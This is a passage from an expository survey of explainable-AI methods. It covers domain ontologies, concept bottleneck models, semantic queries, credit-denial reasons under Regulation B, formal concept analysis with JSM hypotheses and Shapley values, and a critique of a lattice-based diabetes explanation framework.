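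XPLAIN separates general components from domain-specific ones more cleanly than EMYCIN does. For a new area of medicine, Swartout expected to replace the domain model and the principles while keeping the automatic programmer and the English generator. Some of the principles would carry over, though, since most of those for digitalis sensitivity applied to any drug. He also expected the approach to work outside medicine, but his evidence came from rewriting major parts of one program.

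XPLAIN depends on recorded design reasons, but a trained classifier takes its rules from examples, so there are no such reasons to record. Anyone who wants a justification has to compare the finished classifier with what the field already knows. Even for hand-written rules, Clancey (1993) later took a more modest view of justifications in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, describing them as design rationales made after the fact that help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

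### The domain-ontology argument

Kovalerchuk and colleagues include this comparison with the field's knowledge in their definition of an explanation. They call a model explainable if a domain expert understands what it states and how to apply it to new cases. They call the model explained only if the expert also accepts it because of domain knowledge beyond the dataset. A decision rule on three familiar measurements can be clear and accurate even though the expert has no idea why it should work. They compare such a rule to Kepler's laws, which fitted the motion of the planets before physics had a theory to explain them.

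Explanations should use only the terms of the domain's ontology, which usually rules out weighted sums. One proposal for linear models is to replace the sloping boundary between two classes with a staircase. Each step becomes a rule that gives a range for every feature in its own units, and a user with a new case needs to see only the rule that covers it. Adding steps makes the staircase follow the boundary more closely but produces more rules, and cases that fall between the staircase and the original boundary get the wrong class.

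Kovalerchuk and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a radiologist wrote rules with words like "large", an algorithm derived rules with numerical thresholds from the data, and the expert then checked whether the two sets were consistent. This comparison is harder to make in fields that lack theory or whose experts disagree, and they do not resolve either case. A field without theory may still have a vocabulary for explanations. For example, a film-rating model's output can be explained in terms of genre, cast and running time, although nobody knows how these ought to combine. Where experts disagree, a designer has to choose whose theory to use, and that choice could determine whether the model counts as "explained".

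The definition also has an odd consequence. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier correctly showed that it relied on header words, and no expert on religion would have accepted the classifier after seeing that explanation. An expert's approval is therefore evidence about the model, and the explanation's fidelity needs to be measured separately.

### Building a model on concepts that experts name

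One way to get explanations in expert terms is to make the classifier use those terms. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split an image classifier in two. A neural network *g* turns the image into scores for named concepts, and a second model *f* predicts the class from those scores alone:

$$\hat{y}=f(g(x))$$

For knee X-rays, the concepts are findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output is a grade for the severity of arthritis. A radiologist can look at the concept scores behind a high grade and correct any that are wrong. If the network has missed a bone spur, she enters the right value and *f* recalculates the grade. Correcting up to two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. SHAP values don't allow this kind of correction, because changing one has no effect on the classifier.

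The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, an ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the images. The bottleneck model misclassified about 20% when its two parts were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately. Joint training can change the concept scores in ways that improve the final prediction, so some of the accuracy it recovers may come from scores that represent their concepts less faithfully.

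Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was always no, yet the model predicted odd or even well above chance. Scores of 0.02 and 0.07 both mean "not a 4", but the difference between them carries information about the digit's shape. In a medical model, "bone spurs: 0.3" could likewise carry information about something other than bone spurs, and the radiologist would be unable to tell from the score. Forcing every score to yes or no removes most of this extra information but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

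### Searching an ontology for a description

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and describes its decisions in the terms of a supplied ontology. The search procedure stays the same from field to field. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, look for a database query that returns the same cases the classifier puts in a class. They need a set of images with a formal description of what each one contains. Their algorithm then works as follows:

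1. It writes out the full description of every image that the classifier put in the class.
2. It finds the two descriptions that appear most alike and replaces them with the most specific description that covers both.
3. It removes redundant parts, and drops the result if it mentions more objects than a set limit.
4. It repeats the last two steps until fewer than two descriptions remain, keeping each merged description as a candidate explanation.

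If *A* is the set of images that match a candidate and *B* the set that the classifier put in the class, the quality of the candidate is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}$$

If a description has a precision of 1 on that dataset, every image that matches it is in the class. A recall of 1 means that every image in the class matches the description.

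The test used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Images of class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training images the large cube was always grey. The network reached 99.4% accuracy on validation images with the same bias. On test images without it, the network correctly classified only 118 of the 750 in class 1. The best description of the images it put in that class was a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.66. Liartis and colleagues then removed parts of the description by hand. Without the metal object, it covered 93 of the 125 images that the network had put in the class, up from 83, still without exceptions. Without "grey", it matched 108 of them but also 547 images that the network had put in other classes, so the network had evidently learned to rely on the cube being grey.

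This is an impressive result for an explanation in plain terms, and it comes with fidelity measures. But the case was easy, because the vocabulary had only 17 concepts and one relation, "contains", and whoever generated the pictures already had a complete list of their contents. If the network had relied on shadows or on the positions of the shapes, no description in this vocabulary could have shown it. For class 2, the description with perfect precision listed five objects and covered only 9% of the images the network assigned to that class. Liartis and colleagues name medicine as a future application and note that there is no standard way to produce the annotated dataset. A hospital would need X-rays with their findings already recorded in formal terms, which takes much the same annotation work as a concept bottleneck model, though on fewer images.

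Concept induction is a closely related method. Given positive and negative examples, it searches an ontology for an expression that is true of all the positives and none of the negatives, or as close to that as it can get. Exact algorithms are very slow on large ontologies, so Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, used a faster approximate one on a hierarchy of about 1.86 million Wikipedia categories. Because volunteers maintain the categories, some contained each other in loops, which the researchers had to break before using the hierarchy.

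The researchers took pairs of scenes, such as gazebos and bowling alleys, and had the algorithm list seven concepts that fitted the first set of images and not the second. Participants preferred lists written by people to the algorithm's lists 87% of the time. They also preferred the algorithm's lists 87% of the time to those it produced after the researchers had shuffled the two sets. Preferences varied considerably between pairs. The algorithm's list beat the human list by 75 votes to 23 for poolrooms against driveways, but lost to the shuffled list by 74 to 24 for valleys against yards.

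That experiment involved no classifier, so it shows that the concepts can describe a difference between two groups of images, but it doesn't test their fidelity to a classifier. In a second experiment, on the errors of a real classifier, the lists helped people tell groups of images apart, though less than human lists did. The algorithm's concepts also tended to be more abstract than the ones people chose, and the researchers had to filter out the abstract ones. A hierarchy drawn from a general encyclopedia covers almost everything, but it doesn't identify the categories that matter to a specialist. The diabetes framework of Sangroya and colleagues also combines a general procedure with a supplied ontology, but it uses a small medical one.

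### Reasons for refusing credit

In some fields, law or custom fixes the form of an explanation. A US lender that turns down a consumer's application for credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons specifically. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

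The commentary also describes ways for a lender that uses a points system to find the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and pick the factors on which she falls furthest short. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, those who just passed | Average, all applicants |
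|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Length of employment | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 18 | 17 |

She falls furthest short on length of employment (15 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (12 points) when compared with all applicants. The regulator accepts either comparison, so two lenders with the same points system could list different reasons first. SHAP also depends on the choice of reference population, but here the regulator has narrowed that choice to two populations and any other method that gives substantially similar results.

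The regulation comes with sample forms that list common reasons. If a lender's actual reason is missing from the form, the lender must disclose the factor it used rather than tick the nearest reason, even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to repaying a loan. The rule thus puts fidelity ahead of familiarity, the reverse of what Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask for. A lender can also comply without telling applicants what would get the loan approved, which many of them would want to know.

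Ranking the factors is simple in a points system because the points add up. A lender with a neural network needs another way to rank them, possibly SHAP. Any doubt about the SHAP values then also applies to the reasons in the legal notice, even though the notice would look the same as one based on a points system.

### Do automatically found features match those of experts?

Much of the work of tailoring explanations to a domain would be unnecessary if general methods already found the units that experts use. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *The FIX Benchmark*, working with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine. The data include maps of matter in the universe, chest X-rays, images from gallbladder surgery, and text to be judged for politeness or emotion. A method divides each input into groups of features, such as regions of an image, and the benchmark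 scores how well the groups match what the experts consider meaningful.

For some of the data, experts have marked the correct groups. The score of a proposed group is its overlap with the best-matching expert group, meaning the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a radiologist outlines a 100-pixel region of a lung, and the software proposes a region of 150 pixels, 50 of which lie inside her outline. Together they cover 200 pixels, so the score is 50/200, or 0.25. For other data, nobody can mark groups by hand, so the experts supply a formula instead. Cosmologists, for example, think in terms of dense clusters and empty voids, so a good region in a map of matter consists mostly of one or the other.

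The benchmark averages these scores over the *d* features of an input:

$$\text{FIXScore}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g\in G_i}\text{ExpertAlign}(g,x)$$

Here *G<sub>i</sub>* is the set of proposed groups that contain feature *i*. Averaging by feature stops a method from raising its score by proposing the same good group many times. Jin and colleagues found that popular ways of grouping features aligned poorly with expert knowledge. This supports tailoring the vocabulary, at least in fields as specialised as these, but it does not show that the classifiers themselves use the experts' units. A network might classify X-rays by patches that match no anatomical structure, and a faithful explanation of it would rightly score low.

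*T-FIX* (2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers, in seven fields including surgery and astronomy. Its metrics, developed with experts, measure how closely an explanation's content matches the considerations a specialist would raise. It rightly treats this agreement as separate from faithfulness, because a language model trained on many textbooks can list a surgeon's usual considerations whether or not they influenced its answer.

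### Expert time, missing words and plausible errors

The most obvious drawback of tailoring is that it takes experts' time, and more of their time does not always help. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. Clancey attributes this to experts dropping intermediate steps that stay the same from patient to patient. A team that builds an ontology by interviewing experts may therefore be collecting reconstructions of the experts' reasoning.

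In the bird experiment, the crowd workers' labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the labels that most of its photographs had received. A bird photographed from behind can therefore be labeled as having a yellow belly, even though its belly isn't visible. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also trains the network to infer the belly from the species, while the explanation presents the species as inferred from the belly.

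A domain vocabulary can also lack a term for the real reason behind a prediction, and the effect depends on how the framework is built. A concept bottleneck model with too few concepts loses accuracy or encodes the missing information in its concept scores. A semantic query shows low precision or recall, so the user can at least see that something is missing. When a system must always select one of a list of expert rules, the user has no sign that none of them fits.

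The most serious drawback of tailoring is that it can produce explanations that satisfy experts but are wrong. Clancey describes how students have long been taught that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited this account, but students still find it useful for remembering the rule. This does little harm to a student who only needs the rule, but a familiar story gives someone auditing a classifier a reason to stop looking. A bar chart of odd-looking weights may be harder to read, but an auditor is less likely to mistake it for medical knowledge. Tailored explanations therefore need stricter tests of fidelity than general ones, although in the experiments above only the semantic queries came with a measure of fidelity.

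### Rewording by language models

Language models have made it easy to tailor an explanation's wording to its reader. A developer can run SHAP, pass the numbers to a language model, and ask for a paragraph that suits a nurse or a loan officer. Zytek, Pidò and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Explingo*. One language model turns a list of feature contributions into a narrative, and another grades the narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives scored well, particularly when the prompt included a few human-written examples, but grading remained difficult in complex domains.

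*MetaExplainer* (2025) gives the language model a larger role. The system restates the user's question in machine-readable form, runs a suitable explanation method, and has the language model summarise the output, with an ontology of explanation types as a guide. On a diabetes dataset, it scored 59% on F1, which combines precision and recall, for restating questions, and 67% on a measure of how well the final text used the material supplied. Many errors therefore arise before the summary is written, and a fluent summary is of little use to the user if it answers a question she did not ask.

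Rewording an explanation changes the framework's presentation but not its procedure, so the SHAP values stay the same. Whether it changes the other two parts, vocabulary and background knowledge, is less clear. If SHAP gives Aarav's BMI of 23.2 a small positive contribution, a faithful rewording is "your BMI slightly raised the predicted risk". A language model may well write "your BMI is slightly above normal, which raised the risk". That sentence adds background knowledge that nobody chose or recorded, because it relies on a normal range that came from neither SHAP nor the classifier. It is also false under the more common cutoff of 25.

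Swartout warned about a similar problem in 1983, when many programs explained themselves with sentences a programmer had written in advance. Programmers could change the code and the sentences independently, so the explanations might no longer match what the program did. With a language model, the text can change from one run to the next while the classifier stays the same. Supplying the domain's ranges in the prompt and forbidding any others would at least make the background knowledge explicit, and that knowledge could come from an ontology such as XPLAIN's domain model. An automatic grader like *Explingo*'s helps with a different part of the problem by comparing the narrative with the SHAP values it came from. A narrative can still receive full marks for accuracy while repeating a SHAP value that misdescribes the classifier.

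## What is a concept lattice, and how does it yield reasons for a class?

In most of the tailored frameworks above, people supplied the concepts that an explanation could use. A concept lattice is instead a hierarchy of concepts that an algorithm derives from a table of data. The mathematical theory of these hierarchies is called formal concept analysis (FCA). Kuznetsov (2001), in *Machine Learning on the Basis of Formal Concept Analysis*, traces it to a paper by Rudolf Wille, whose research group in Darmstadt developed it from the early 1980s. Wille and Bernhard Ganter later wrote the standard textbook.

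### From a table to a lattice

FCA starts from a formal context, a yes/no table that records which objects have which attributes. In symbols it is a triple (*G*, *M*, *I*), where *G* is the set of objects, *M* is the set of attributes, and *I* contains the pair (*g*, *m*) whenever object *g* has attribute *m*. In the invented example below, the objects are four patients, and someone has already decided which glucose and BMI values count as high.

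| Patient | High glucose | High BMI | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | × | × | |
| P2 | × | × | × |
| P3 | | × | × |
| P4 | | | × |

Two operations, the derivation operators, translate between rows and columns. Both have a prime as their symbol:

$$A'=\{m\in M : \text{every } g\in A \text{ has } m\},\qquad B'=\{g\in G : g \text{ has every } m\in B\}$$

For a set of patients *A*, *A′* is the set of attributes that all of them have. For a set of attributes *B*, *B′* is the set of patients who have all of them. P1 and P3 share only a high BMI, so {P1, P3}′ = {high BMI}. P2 has a high BMI too, so {high BMI}′ = {P1, P2, P3}. The sets {P1, P2, P3} and {high BMI} determine each other, so the pair is a formal concept. A formal concept consists of a set of objects *A*, the extent, and a set of attributes *B*, the intent, with *A′* = *B* and *B′* = *A*.

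In a small table, one can find every intent by hand. The intents are each patient's set of attributes, the set of attributes shared by any group of patients, and the full set of attributes. The four patients give six concepts.

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | (none) |
| P1, P2, P3 | High BMI |
| P2, P3, P4 | Over 40 |
| P1, P2 | High glucose, high BMI |
| P2, P3 | High BMI, over 40 |
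| P2 | High glucose, high BMI, over 40 |

One concept is more specific than another if its extent lies inside the other's, which is the same as having a larger intent:

$$(A_1,B_1)\le(A_2,B_2)\iff A_1\subseteq A_2\iff B_2\subseteq B_1$$

The concept with all four patients is therefore at the top. Directly below it are "high BMI" and "over 40". "High glucose, high BMI" is below "high BMI" but not "over 40", while "high BMI, over 40" is below both. P2's concept, with all three attributes, is at the bottom. The order is a lattice because any two concepts have a most specific concept above them and a most general one below them. For example, the most specific concept above both "high glucose, high BMI" and "high BMI, over 40" is "high BMI".

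The table also gives rules called implications. An implication *B* → *D* holds if every object with the attributes in *B* also has those in *D*, that is, if *B′* ⊆ *D′*. P1 and P2 have high glucose, and both also have a high BMI, so high glucose implies high BMI. The reverse fails because P3 has a high BMI without high glucose. This implication is why only six of the eight subsets of the three attributes are intents. "High glucose" alone and "high glucose, over 40" are not intents because they leave out the high BMI that always comes with high glucose. The implication holds for these four patients, but adding one patient with high glucose and without a high BMI would break it.

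### Reasons for a class

Now suppose that a classifier labels P1 and P2 diabetic and P3 and P4 not diabetic. The usual rule for turning concepts into reasons comes from the JSM method, which Viktor Finn proposed in the late 1970s and named after John Stuart Mill. Mill had argued that if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or effect. Kuznetsov's work restates Finn's rule in terms of formal concepts. A set of attributes *H* is a hypothesis for a class if it meets two conditions:

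1. *H* is an intent of the table that contains only members of the class, so it is everything that some group of members has in common.
2. No object outside the class has all the attributes in *H*. In symbols, *H* ⊄ *g′* and *H* ≠ *g′* for every such object *g*.

P1 and P2 share high glucose and high BMI. P3 lacks high glucose and P4 lacks both, so "high glucose, high BMI" qualifies as a reason for the diabetic class. P2's full description also qualifies, but it only adds "over 40" to a set that already did. The minimal hypotheses, those that contain no smaller hypothesis, are enough to classify new cases.

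High glucose alone also separates the two classes, but it is not a hypothesis, because both diabetic patients have a high BMI too. Many learning methods search for a minimal description that covers the positive cases and excludes the negative ones, while the JSM method, as Kuznetsov explains, searches for the greatest similarity among the positive cases. This is a weakness for explanation, because the hypothesis gives high BMI as part of the reason even if the classifier uses only glucose.

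The negative class has no hypothesis. The only attribute P3 and P4 share is "over 40", and the other candidate is P3's own description, "high BMI, over 40". Both candidates fail because P2, who is diabetic, has both attributes.

A new case therefore has four possible outcomes. It goes into one of the two classes if its description contains hypotheses for only that class. The result is contradictory if the description contains hypotheses for both classes and undetermined if it contains none. P3 and P4 are undetermined, so the lattice gives no reason for the classifier's decision on either. As a surrogate for the classifier, the hypotheses agree with it on two of the four patients, a fidelity of 50% if an undetermined result counts as a disagreement. A new patient with high glucose and a normal BMI would also be undetermined, although every high-glucose patient in the table is diabetic.

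The JSM method guards against this with the principle of sufficient ground. Hypotheses that rest on at least two objects should classify the original examples correctly, and if they don't, the analyst should regard them as unjustified and add more examples. By that standard, even the reason for the diabetic class is not yet acceptable. But adding patients would not help here, because P2 has every attribute in the table and therefore has any combination of them that non-diabetic patients might share.

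FCA ignores empty cells, so the table needs a new column, such as "glucose not high". P3 and P4 then share "over 40" and "glucose not high", and neither diabetic patient has both, so these two attributes form a hypothesis for the negative class. But the hypothesis includes being over 40 as part of the reason for *not* having diabetes, only because P3 and P4 both happen to be over 40.

Kuznetsov also describes generalised hypotheses, which allow exceptions, or "hindrances". In the original table, this gives "over 40, unless high glucose and high BMI are also present" as a reason for the negative class. The rule now classifies P3 and P4 correctly, but it would also label a 50-year-old with high glucose and a normal BMI as not diabetic, because the table contains no such patient as a counterexample. I expect most physicians would prefer the plain rule, which leaves this patient undetermined.

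A hypothesis is also weaker than a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's decision whatever the other features are. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) defines an "abductive explanation" as a minimal such set. Finding one requires reasoning about all possible inputs, while testing a hypothesis requires only the rows of the table. Suppose the classifier also uses smoking status, and all four patients are non-smokers. If the classifier labelled every smoker healthy, "high glucose, high BMI" would still be a hypothesis, but it would not be a sufficient reason.

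### Dividing the credit within a hypothesis

A hypothesis does not show which of its attributes matters most. Ignatov and Kwuida (2020), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Classification with Shapley Values*, proposed using Shapley values to divide the credit. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, explain why the SHAP software does not apply directly: a lattice method can refuse to classify a case or reach a contradiction. They keep the Shapley formula and replace the expected output with a simpler value for each set of attributes *S*:

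$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains a positive hypothesis and no negative one}\\ -1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains a negative hypothesis and no positive one}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This version needs no reference population, but the training table still matters, since the hypotheses come from it.

Their example has eight credit applicants, four in each class, described by gender, age group, education and salary. The minimal hypotheses for the positive class are "high salary" and "woman, middle-aged, higher education, average salary". Those for the negative class are "secondary education", "man, low salary" and "woman, old, specialist education, average salary". Each four-attribute hypothesis is the full description of one applicant. Finn's original version would have excluded both because it required a hypothesis to cover at least two applicants. The table shows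 the results for four new applicants.

| New applicant | Hypotheses in the description | Result | Shapley values other than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, young, specialist education, high salary | High salary (+) | Positive | High salary +1 |
| Woman, old, higher education, average salary | None | Undetermined | None |
| Man, middle-aged, secondary education, low salary | Secondary education (−); man, low salary (−) | Negative | Secondary education −2/3, man −1/6, low salary −1/6 |
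| Man, old, secondary education, high salary | High salary (+); secondary education (−) | Contradictory | High salary +1, secondary education −1 |

The third applicant's attributes can be added one at a time in every possible order, with credit going to the attribute that changes the value. Middle age never changes it, so only the order of the other three matters. Adding secondary education brings the value to −1 unless "man" and "low salary" have already done so together. That happens in two of the six orders, so secondary education gets the credit in the other four, or 2/3. "Man" gets the credit only when it is added second, after "low salary", which is one order in six. "Low salary" also gets the credit in one order in six, when it is added second, after "man".

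The values add up to 1 for a positive classification, −1 for a negative one and 0 otherwise. When the total is 0, the individual values show whether there are strong reasons on both sides, as for the last applicant, or none on either, as for the second.

Kwuida and Ignatov also ran the method on a public dataset of 101 animals, with birds as the positive class. They held out a chicken and a worm for testing, and the method classified both correctly. The other birds yielded a single hypothesis with six attributes: feathers, eggs, a backbone, breathing, two legs and a tail. The chicken's explanation gives each attribute 1/6 of the credit. A zoologist would hardly consider feathers and a backbone equally important, since only birds have feathers but many other animals have backbones. When a case contains only one hypothesis, every attribute in it is necessary for that hypothesis, so Shapley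 values always split the credit equally. In the diabetes example, P1 would get 1/2 for high glucose and 1/2 for high BMI, regardless of which one the classifier used.

When several hypotheses apply, the values depend on how the hypotheses overlap. Four hypotheses for "not a bird" apply to the aardvark. Having four legs is a hypothesis by itself and gets −0.517, while producing milk, which appears only in a hypothesis with two other attributes, gets about −0.017. With only two test animals, the experiment shows little about how well the method works on new cases.

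### How many concepts there are, and how to prune them

An intent identifies its concept, and so does an extent, so a table cannot have more concepts than it has subsets of attributes or subsets of objects:

$$\text{number of concepts}\le 2^{\min(|G|,\,|M|)}$$

A table of four patients and three attributes can have at most 8 concepts. Many tables stay far below their limit, as the animal data did with 357 concepts when its 20 or so yes/no attributes would allow about a million. But a table with 20 objects and 20 attributes reaches its limit of 1,048,576 concepts if each object lacks exactly one attribute and no two lack the same one. A lattice of that size is too large for a person to read, though a computer can handle it.

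An analyst can simplify the table without changing the shape of the lattice by merging identical rows or columns, or by deleting any row that equals the overlap of other rows or has every attribute. P2 has every attribute, so deleting it leaves six concepts in the same order. But deleting it does change the reasons. P2 was the only counterexample to "over 40" as a reason for the negative class, so without it "over 40" becomes a hypothesis. An analyst who wants reasons therefore needs to look for hypotheses before reducing the table.

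Grouping attributes, for instance by replacing "jacket" and "ski pants" with "outerwear", always reduces the number of columns in the table but can increase the number of concepts in the lattice. Suppose one patient has diabetes and takes insulin, another has asthma and uses an inhaler, and a third has neither illness nor treatment. This table has four concepts. Merging insulin and inhaler into "has treatment" adds a fifth, which groups the two treated patients. *On the Size of ∃-Generalized Concepts* (2017) constructs a family of lattices that grow in this way and works out the largest possible increase.

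Other methods discard concepts, and *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (Kuznetsov and Makhalova, 2016) reviews several of them. An iceberg lattice keeps only concepts whose extents reach a chosen size. It is efficient to compute because the algorithm can start at the top and stop wherever extents become too small, but it loses rare concepts. In the four-patient table, a minimum of three patients would remove "high glucose, high BMI", the only minimal reason for the diabetic class. The same would happen in any dataset where the class of interest is uncommon, as many diseases are.

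An analyst can instead rank concepts by stability, the share of subsets of the extent that still have exactly the same intent:

$$\text{stability}(A,B)=\frac{|\{C\subseteq A : C'=B\}|}{2^{|A|}}$$

The extent {P1, P2} has four subsets. Two of them, {P1} and {P1, P2}, have exactly "high glucose, high BMI" in common, so the concept's stability is 0.5. {P2} also has "over 40", and the empty set counts as having every attribute. The concept depends on P1, because without her in the table "over 40" would become part of the reason for diabetes. Kuznetsov and Makhalova therefore treat stability as a measure of overfitting, meaning dependence on the particular examples in the table.

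Exact stability takes a lot of computation on large tables, so researchers estimate it by random sampling or use bounds that are easier to compute. One of these bounds, Δ-stability, is the smallest number of objects that a concept's extent loses at the next step down the lattice. The Sofia algorithm uses it to compute only the most stable concepts. I think stability is a better guide than size when rare cases matter, though concepts with few objects also tend to have low stability.

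Background knowledge can restrict the lattice too. For example, the analyst may declare that one attribute counts only when another is present, and the algorithm then skips every concept that breaks the rule. Kuznetsov and Makhalova call this the most well-reasoned way to select concepts, but they note that it requires domain experts or some other reliable source. A framework that depends on such rules is not fully domain-independent.

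Recent systems avoid building the full lattice. In *Lattice theory for machine learning*, Vinogradov (2021) generates hypotheses by random sampling and gives a result on how many are enough. In *CNC-TP*, Souissi, Boissier and Meddouri (2026) build a partial lattice around the most relevant attributes.

### Why the theory is domain-neutral

The definitions above apply to any kind of objects and attributes. Kuznetsov illustrates the hypothesis rule with snow chains for car tyres, where the class is "expensive", and mentions drug research, where the attributes are parts of molecules and the class is a biological effect. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mwafise, 2024) surveys methods built on ordered sets, including lattices, for tables, text, images, graphs and time series. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same definitions of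 context, concept and lattice to study language models.

We can check this neutrality by renaming the four patients as borrowers and replacing high glucose with "missed a payment", high BMI with "high debt" and over 40 with "rents a home". The crosses stay where they are, so the six concepts, the implication and the hypothesis stay the same. A borrower is now a bad risk because she has missed a payment and has high debt. This is a stronger form of domain-independence than that of LIME or SHAP, which both need a way of altering inputs that suits the data.

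A drawback of this approach is that the table leaves out everything that makes glucose different from a missed payment. A glucose reading just above the cutoff and one far above it become the same cross. An implication can reflect a biological mechanism, a definition or an accident of which patients came to the clinic, and the crosses look the same in each case. The credit example gives "man, low salary" as a reason for the negative class. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, but the algorithm treats the gender column like any other, so someone who knows the law has to remove it.

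The lattice's structure also doesn't depend on how common a case is. Adding a thousand patients with exactly P1's attributes would leave the same six intents and change only measures such as extent size and stability. But a single error can disqualify a reason. If a thousand diabetic patients have high glucose and a high BMI, and a clerk mistakenly records one healthy patient as having both, "high glucose, high BMI" no longer counts as a reason for the class.

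## How does the lattice framework proposed as domain-independent explain a classifier?

A yes/no table leaves out meaning, and an explanation for a physician has to restore some of it. Sangroya and colleagues, who presented their framework at a 2019 workshop on formal concept analysis and artificial intelligence, take this meaning from a diabetes ontology. Nothing else in the framework is medical, so the claim of domain-independence seems plausible at first.

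### From a patient's record to a reason

Besides the classifier and the ontology, the framework needs the classifier's training data. Sangroya and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They use the ontology to replace each number with a range. A diastolic blood pressure of 66, for example, is in the low range.
2. They treat each range as a yes/no attribute, divide the training patients by diagnosis, and build one lattice for patients with diabetes and another for patients without.
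3. They compare a new patient's ranges with the intents of both lattices. If only one lattice matches, the patient gets its class. Otherwise the result is undetermined.
4. They run the black box, a neural network, on the same patient.
5. They change the patient's features one at a time and repeat the comparison with the lattices. If changing a feature changes the outcome, they hold that feature responsible for it.

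Before matching, the framework discards any intent that is contained in an intent of the other lattice. Suppose some diabetic patients have only a high BMI in common, while some healthy patients share a high BMI and a low blood pressure. A high BMI then occurs in both classes, so it can't be a reason for calling someone diabetic. The remaining intents are much the same as the hypotheses of the JSM method.

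The ontology consists of three-part statements, such as "body mass index, has normal range, < 23". Sangroya and colleagues downloaded a diabetes ontology from an online library and then coded its concepts and relations in a standard ontology language. The downloaded ontology came from the BioMedBridges project (2015), which gave it the status "alpha", meaning an early version. BioMedBridges' *Development of co annotated mouse human datasets* describes how the project mined the literature for terms that describe type 2 diabetes and obesity in mice and humans, which experts sorted by stage of disease. A vocabulary for labelling research data doesn't need clinical cutoffs, so Sangroya and colleagues may have had to add the ranges, which they attribute to medical experts. Of the seven statements they print, only the three that give ranges could affect the lattices, since the other four give synonyms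 or place type 2 diabetes under diabetes.

### The diabetes test

Sangroya and colleagues tested the framework on the Pima Indians diabetes data, a public table of medical measurements. After they removed missing and invalid values, 540 patients remained for training and 150 for testing. Their black box was an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences.

| | Neural network | Lattice classifier |
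|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| Precision | 77% | 72% |
| Recall | 63% | 90% |

Precision and recall here compare each classifier's diabetic labels with the real diagnoses. Sangroya and colleagues did not set out to beat the network, and they suspect it would do better with more data.

They then altered the features and tabulated each one's relative importance for the two classes. They mention 11 features, but the table lists eight.

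| Feature | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | 15.6% | 36.7% |
| Glucose | 13.2% | 37.5% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 16.4% | 42.18% |
| Skin fold thickness | 12.5% | 41.4% |
| Insulin | 11.7% | 43.7% |
| BMI | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Family history score | 9.3% | 43.7% |
| Age | 5.4% | 40.6% |

Sangroya and colleagues conclude from a table of percentages that blood pressure matters most for a diabetes outcome and age least, and that BMI matters most for the opposite outcome. They don't state what the percentages are shares of, and the figures add up to 95% for diabetes and 331% for the opposite outcome. All sixteen figures match whole numbers of patients out of 128, with the extra decimals cut off. If that is the right reading, the diabetes figures represent 21 patients for blood pressure and 20 for number of pregnancies, and the figures for the opposite outcome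 represent 58 for BMI and 56 for each of the next two features. These differences are too small to support a ranking. This reading would also leave out 22 of the 150 patients in the test set, who may be those the lattices left undetermined.

Glucose ranks third for diabetes and seventh of eight for no diabetes, which is odd because diabetes is a disorder of blood sugar. A physician would want to know whether the network really gives glucose so little weight, but the table can't show this.

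### The explanation describes the wrong classifier

In the printed algorithm, the network classifies each patient once, using her original values, and only the lattice classifier receives the altered versions. If the network relied entirely on glucose but the lattice classifier changed its result when blood pressure changed, the framework would wrongly name blood pressure as responsible for the network's classification. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem by sending altered cases to the classifier they are explaining.

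Sangroya and colleagues appear to build the lattices from the patients' real diagnoses, not from the network's predictions, so the lattice classifier is a separate model rather than a surrogate fitted to the network. *A Novel Approach to Explainable AI using Formal Concept Lattice* (Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah, 2022) likewise describes it as independent of the black box. The lattice classifier could still stand in for the network if the two nearly always agreed.

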